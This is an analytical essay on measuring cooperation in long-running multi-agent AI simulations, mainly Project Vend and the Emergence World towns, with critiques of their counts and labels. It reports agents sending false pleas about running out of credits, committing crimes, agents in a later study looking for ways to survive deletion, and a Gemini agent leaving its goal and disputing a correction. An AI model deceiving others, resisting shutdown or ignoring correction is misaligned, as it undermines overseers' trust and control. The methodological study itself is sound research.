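A supervisor can also make an agent less generous. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. According to The Decoder, the manager's job was to set business goals and approve strategies, because Claudius had priced its goods naively. Anthropic reported that the shop became profitable. Discounts fell by roughly 80 percent after the manager arrived, according to a CalcSnippets blog post, *Project Vend's Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*.

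The improvement can't be credited to the manager alone, because Anthropic also switched to newer models, opened shops in New York and London, and changed the software. But the case illustrates why one might score the supervised group as a system. It makes no difference to customers whether Claudius or Seymour Cash refused the discount. People also routinely call a fishery with quotas and inspectors well run without asking whether each fisher would hold back unsupervised. The argument is strongest where agents choose their own supervision, because a mediator that they designed and approved partly expresses their preferences. Agents make this choice in *CoopEval* and the election experiment, and the inhabitants of *Emergence World* vote on their own rules.

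In the opposite case, the agents merely follow the supervisor. In AgentDynEx, the user picks the milestones and the agents don't know that a supervisor exists. Shen and colleagues give their agents notes and instruct them to follow the notes. If every model obeyed such notes, all would cooperate at similar rates under the same supervisor, and the scores would measure the supervisor's preferences and the models' obedience. The supervisor is also a model with its own disposition. If its developer trained it to be considerate, it might steer fishers toward restraint even when its only instruction is to prevent stalls.

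To separate the two, researchers can place the same agents under supervisors with different aims. All the supervisors would run on the same model, have the same powers and be able to act at the same moments, and only the line that states their aim would differ. In an invented example, two models might have these cooperation rates in the fishery:

| Supervisor's aim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
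| No supervisor | 60% | 40% |
| Prevent errors and stalls | 62% | 70% |
| Largest joint catch | 68% | 92% |
| Largest catch for Fisher A | 55% | 12% |

Model A's rate changes by 13 points between the last two supervisors and model B's by 80. Model A cooperates at roughly the same rate whoever supervises it, so its score is reasonable evidence about the model, while B's score mostly depends on the supervisor. A researcher who used only the supervisor with the joint aim would conclude that B is more cooperative. The supervisor that only prevents errors also raises B's rate by 30 points. Either B had been making mistakes that looked like defection, or the supervisor encouraged restraint without being asked to. Repeating that row with a different model as supervisor, or checking the supervisor's messages for advice about the size of the catch, would help to distinguish these explanations.

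The harness can also query a copy of the agent for its intended catch just before each intervention. Suppose B intends to take 35 tons, receives a note and takes 25. The log then contains both the planned defection and the cooperation that followed. Later intentions are harder to interpret because earlier notes have already shaped the history B reads. The first intervention in each run therefore gives the cleanest comparison, and researchers can collect many such comparisons by restarting from the same saved round.

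## Observation of agent societies that run for days or weeks

Repeating a simulated town with ten agents, live news and two weeks of history takes much more compute than restarting a two-player fishery from a saved round, which an experimenter can do hundreds of times to compare the continuations. Researchers who build such towns have mostly run each version a few times and described what happened. The best-documented case is *Emergence World*, which Akkil and colleagues built at the company Emergence AI. Its towns used several stabilizing interventions at once, and by design only the model differed from town to town.

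### Ten agents who need credits to stay alive

Each town has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and ten agents with names, personalities and professions. The agents act only by calling tools from a set of more than 120. An agent loses energy constantly and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. A proposal becomes law if 70 percent of the agents vote for it, and agents can also vote to remove an agent permanently.

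An agent can therefore cooperate in many ways, such as donating credits, supporting a fair law or not burning down others' houses. There is no cooperation rate to compute because these actions are not fixed moves in a fixed game. Akkil and colleagues instead report eleven indicators, including survivors, crimes, votes, gifts and declared relationships.

The length of a run is described both as 15 real-time days and as 15 days of simulated time. The two are almost certainly the same, because the towns kept New York time and received New York's live weather, which would not work if they ran faster than real time. A daily log of violations also covers March 29 to April 14, which fits 15 full days plus partial days at the start and end.

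Akkil and colleagues ran each of the five setups "several times" and report one representative run of each. They found that repeat runs of a setup had the same broad outcome but different numbers. They don't publish the number of runs or the spread, so readers can't judge whether the difference between 683 crimes in one town and 352 in another is large for this simulation.

### Five outcomes

Four of the towns each ran all ten agents on a single model, and the fifth mixed the four models. The table combines figures from the paper with the crime counts in Akkil and colleagues' announcement. A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. A false plea is a message in which an agent claims to be out of credits and about to shut down when the credit ledger shows it still has some.

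| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Verified false pleas | New constitutional articles | Credits given, per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 3 | 12 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 7 | 15 | 4.44 |

In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back in the same minute. A little over an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits. Five agents had broken rules by the end of the first day, and everyone was dead within about four days. The violence began on the first evening, so it can't be explained by the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that models turned to crime because they had ample time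 to develop distinct personalities.

The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed one another, but all died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to survive. In the Gemini town, crime rose steadily to the end, but nobody died, and the agents declared 43 of a possible 90 relationships, more than in any other town.

The Claude town looks most cooperative by counts of crimes or laws, but it had the least giving of the three towns with survivors and the most false pleas. Comparing total pleas is unfair to it because its ten agents were active for the whole run. Its 18 pleas in 15 days come to 1.2 a day, about the same as the Grok town's four in four days. Akkil and colleagues also note that one false claim sent to five neighbors counts as five. They estimate that the Claude town's 29 flagged messages, including 11 from declared experiments in spreading false claims, came from about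 six episodes.

Akkil and colleagues consider the Claude town's 98 percent approval rate a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting procedure may have produced part of it. A proposal passed automatically once it had seven votes, including the proposer's own. The system didn't count the proposer's vote as a cast vote, so a proposal needed six cast votes to pass. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal. Agents who would have voted against a proposal may often have arrived after voting had closed.

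The labels that Akkil and colleagues give the towns also don't always follow their rubric. Under the rubric, a town has collapsed if fewer than half of its agents remain, while "dysfunction without governance" requires an intact population. They label the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional even though all its agents died, and the mixed town complex even though seven of ten died. By the rubric's definition, three of the five towns collapsed.

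### Interventions built into every town

Akkil and colleagues don't call these features stabilizing interventions, but several of them fit the definition:

- The harness reassembles the system prompt before every turn. It restates the agent's role, needs, surroundings and general advice. Rules appear in the prompt, in the descriptions of individual tools, and in a constitution that agents can read at the town hall.
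- Compressed summaries replace older events and conversations, while the latest conversations stay in full. According to Akkil and colleagues' project page, the summarizing is recursive, so later summaries build on earlier ones. Agents can search their stored memories for anything else.
- Agents keep diaries. They can also write "soul" entries, statements of their deepest beliefs, which the prompt ranks above all other context.
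- A list of relationships in the prompt gives each one a type, a level of trust and a reason.
- Four system agents work in the background. One manages proposals and carries out those that pass, one writes a daily newspaper, and the other two review blog posts and code.
- Software enforces physical limits. An agent can set fire to a building only if it is standing near it.

The system agents respond to events such as a new proposal or blog post. None of them watches for drift, corrects an agent that has drifted, or sets goals for the town as the manager agent did for the shop in Project Vend. The software limits also allow crime. They determine where an agent can commit arson but leave the choice to the agent, because Akkil and colleagues wanted to observe moral dilemmas.

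None of these features varied between towns. In their limitations section, Akkil and colleagues name population size, roles and duration as natural next steps. Their announcement offers the platform for studying how constraints affect stability, but the reported study did not use it that way. Context windows and temperature (which controls how random a model's choices are) may have varied by accident, because the researchers left both at each vendor's default.

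The content of the repeated instructions matters more here than their number. Each agent has a need called influence, which falls if the agent does nothing. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, but adds that physical violence is criminal. The role descriptions also encourage antisocial behavior. The conflict mediator is supposed to "manufacture productive conflict", by physical confrontation if necessary, and the intelligence specialist should "take what you can". The description of the arson tool calls it an extreme criminal act, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads somewhat like instructions for playing a part.

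The harness repeated both the prohibitions and the temptations at every turn. A model that punches someone may be ignoring the rule or playing an aggressive mediator as instructed, and the crime count doesn't show which.

Some of the rules may not have reached the agents. Akkil and colleagues list deception and hoarding among the explicit prohibitions, but the published prompt bans only violence and theft, the tool descriptions also ban arson, and the five original articles of the constitution forbid none of these. The paper also defines deception as a soft violation that breaks no explicit rule. The Claude agents' false pleas were dishonest, but it is doubtful that they broke an instruction.

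### From the town to the model

In defining the crime indicator, Akkil and colleagues attribute a high count under identical rules to the model rather than the environment. In their limitations section, they make no causal claims about the models and no statistical claims about rankings. Press coverage mostly kept the ranking. In the headline of Angelo's article (2026), Fortune called Claude the safest and reported that Grok had committed 180 crimes before going extinct.

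Every town had the same map, roles, starting credits, tools, and schedule of news and weather, so none of these alone explains why one town had 683 crimes and another had none. If the same broad outcomes did recur in every repeat, chance events at the start are also an unlikely explanation.

It does not show that the models would differ in the same way without the interventions. In the notation of the second section, the study measured Y(m, z) for several models under one bundle z. It contains no Y(m, none), and no run with a single part of the bundle removed. At least four explanations remain for the gap between, say, the Claude and Grok towns:

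1. The models may weigh the repeated text differently. One gives priority to "physical violence is criminal", the other to the sentence before it.
2. They may keep different records. Suppose that Anchor labels Flora a rival after the theft and gives the theft as the reason. The harness then shows Anchor that line before every decision, so the grudge gets the same constant repetition as the rules. An agent that is slower to apply such labels, or that writes kinder diaries, would read a more peaceful history.
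3. The reasoning settings may differ. The Grok town used a version of the model that does not reason before it answers. Written reasoning made a large difference in the memory-curse experiment, so it could matter here too.
4. Each prompt names the model that powers the agent. A model that reads that it is Claude or Grok may act on what it has learned about that name.

Explanations that involve how a model reads and writes are still facts about the model. They describe a multi-track disposition, which can lead to different behavior in different harnesses. If Grok's violence depends on stored grudges, deleting the relationship list might calm the town. If it comes from an eagerness to play the assigned role, rewriting the mediator's description would help more.

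Because the platform builds each prompt from a database, researchers could test this by replacing the model in a running town. At the end of the first day, Claude would take over all ten agents in the Grok town, with their memories, diaries, labels and debts, while Grok continued to run a copy of the town. If the feuds stopped only under Claude, the record alone would not be enough to sustain them. If they continued under both, the record would matter more than the model. *Inherited Goal Drift* used the same idea for a single agent and found that several models continued another model's lapses.

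### What the mixed town shows about norms

Two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini shared the fifth town. Akkil and colleagues conclude from it that alignment depends partly on the surrounding population. They call this normative drift, and their main evidence is a comparison of how often each model broke rules in the two settings, as a share of all its actions:

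| Model | Town of its own | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% |

The drop for Grok is large, and Akkil and colleagues attribute it to a law-abiding majority, but Grok's roles also changed. In its own town, Grok played all ten characters, including Anchor and Flora, who took part in the first fights. In the mixed town, it played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, while Gemini played Anchor and Flora. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both towns. Akkil and colleagues do compare one character, the risk researcher Kade, across models. Kade broke rules in 0.07 percent of actions when played by Claude in the mixed town and in 3.6 percent when played by Grok in the all-Grok town, but the two cases differ in both model and neighbors.

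Agents on the same model also differed greatly. Flora and Mira, both on Gemini, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 recorded violations, at rates of 7.8 and 3.1 percent of their actions. Anchor, also on Gemini and with a role that calls for confrontation, committed three, or 0.6 percent of its actions. Differences this large make a single rate per model a poor summary.

Claude's change attracted the most attention because its agents had committed no crimes in a town of their own. Kade committed all three of their violations in the mixed town. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The announcement presents this as a safe agent that may have learned unsafe norms from its peers. Claude agents could equally have been disposed to retaliate already, with nobody in the Claude town provoking them. Kade committed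 no other crimes, despite the crime wave around it.

Chance is also hard to rule out. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions. At that rate, Kade's 1,826 actions in the Claude town would include about 1.3 violations on average, and if violations are independent, there would be none about a quarter of the time.

The paper and the announcement also give different accounts of the mixed town's crime curve, which rose and then leveled off. According to the paper, the leveling-off may be a sign of saturation or of restraint emerging among the agents. According to the announcement, it coincided with the deaths of seven agents. Because dead agents can't commit crimes, the curve is weak evidence for any new norm.

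Even the raw counts for this town are inconsistent. The announcement gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, while a narrative in the paper's appendix gives 56. The breakdown is also supposed to include only punches, thefts and arson, yet one of Kade's three violations was a threat. These discrepancies don't change the overall finding that the town was violent and a few agents did most of the damage, but the counts can't support conclusions that depend on small differences.

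### Other long runs

Emergence AI released a second study on September 15, 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days and were identical except for the model. The researchers staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns in these worlds. HuffPost Greece's *Πείραμα με AI agents* (2026) dates the start to June 29. Agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to remove another agent. When they came to believe that humans might shut the experiment down, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

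A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, adds that the agents again had names, personalities, roles and an overall goal. The town populated only by Grok agents again ended on the fourth day, after they failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This repeat makes the first study's Grok result less likely to be an accident, but it doesn't show whether Grok or the harness caused it, since the same company ran both studies and may have kept most of the same setup.

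According to the same report, the run used more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion input and output tokens, or just under 59,000 tokens per call. The agents' conversations came to 7.86 million words, a tiny part of what the models processed. Most of the rest was presumably text supplied by the harness, so the way the harness selects and compresses text is a large part of what the agents experience.

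Sage's AI Village is less controlled. Models from several companies pursue assigned goals on the live internet while interacting with one another. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* profiles one of these models, which was assigned to gain Twitter followers and reached about 145 before its account was suspended. It often left that goal to post on GitHub for other agents, until an administrator told it to stop. It also kept a registry of other agents' milestones for days. When GPT-5.1 corrected it about replying to humans, it insisted that its own prompt allowed such replies.

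The agent's favors to the other agents show how hard cooperation is to score in such a setting. They would raise any count of cooperative acts, but they also departed from its assigned goal, so they could count as goal drift. The administrator's order corrected the drift and reduced the help. A researcher who compared the agent's helpfulness before and after the order without knowing about it might conclude that the agent had become less cooperative on its own.

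One version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, has several agents compete, which makes "cooperation" ambiguous in another way. If two rival sellers agree to keep prices high, they are cooperating with each other at the expense of their customers. The sellers' payoffs form a social dilemma, and a high cooperation rate would mean that their cartel was working.

The table compares the three observed societies. A dash marks a detail that the accounts above do not supply.

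| | Emergence World | Emergence World 2 | AI Village (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 days | 16 days | – |
| History handling | Recursive summaries, searchable memories, diaries, relationship labels | – | – |
| Repeated instructions | Role and rules in the prompt every turn, rules on tools | Roles and an overall goal, repetition unstated | An assigned goal, repetition unstated |
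| Supervisor | Four system agents for proposals, news, blog posts and code | – | – |
| Human intervention | None reported | Staged attacks and false news | An administrator stopped it from posting for others |
| Reported cooperation | From no crimes to 683; 0 to 10 survivors | Lies, thefts, a vote to remove an agent; the Grok town failed to cooperate | Posted for other agents; a dispute with GPT-5.1 |

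The gaps are largest in the rows that matter most for stabilization. Accounts of these runs focus more on what the agents did to one another than on how often their histories were summarized. Even Akkil and colleagues, who publish their prompts in unusual detail, do not report which model writes the compressed summaries, how often it writes them, or how long they are. Without that information, another team could copy the town's rules and still give its agents quite different records of their past. Human intervention is also easy to omit, because an operator who restarts a stuck agent may regard the restart as maintenance.

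### What short games miss

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports a growing argument that understanding groups of agents requires long, qualitatively rich environments. The Claude town is one of the better examples of why length matters. The classifier that searched its log for violations found none on the first nine dates and 29 on the last eight, all messages it classed as deceptive. A one-week test would have missed them. This counts against Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that a town's first week is enough to predict its final state, though the suggestion may still hold for survival and crime.

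The classifier missed some actions, including up to 200 in the Claude town because of technical failures, so the first false plea may have come earlier than the first one logged. Some of the 29 messages belonged to experiments that took the agents time to set up, so the rise could be due to that setup time rather than to drift. Starting a run with a week of invented peaceful history could help to tell whether the delay depends on the length of the record or on something that happened in the town.

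Long observation also reveals behavior that needs a rare trigger. Kade retaliated only after nine days and two house fires. An experimenter who had not seen this would have had little reason to test how a Claude agent reacts to repeated arson by one neighbor. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to act, which cannot happen in a repeated game because the harness requires every player to move in every round.

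The agents also change the rules they live under. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution, including a tax on inaction, and agents in several towns traded offers for votes. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoffs stay fixed, an agent that behaves well on day 12 may be doing so partly because of a law its neighbors passed on day 2. According to the Bulgarian report, the GPT-5.5 agents in the second study dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while the Gemini 3.5 Flash agents' messages became wordy and full of jargon. If such messages end up in summaries and diaries, later decisions rest on a record that human observers can no longer easily check.

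Ravi Kokku, a co-founder of Emergence AI, told the magazine Shaastra that the aim was to learn how to notice, months later, that working agents had drifted from their goals. Researchers could test key moments from a run like the mixed town by saving the database on the morning of day 10, before Kade's retaliation, and continuing the run many times with and without the relationship list, the diaries or the repeated rules. If Kade spared Flora whenever the list was missing, the stored grudge would be a likely cause. If Kade stole from Flora in most continuations under every condition, its retaliation would be much better evidence about the model.
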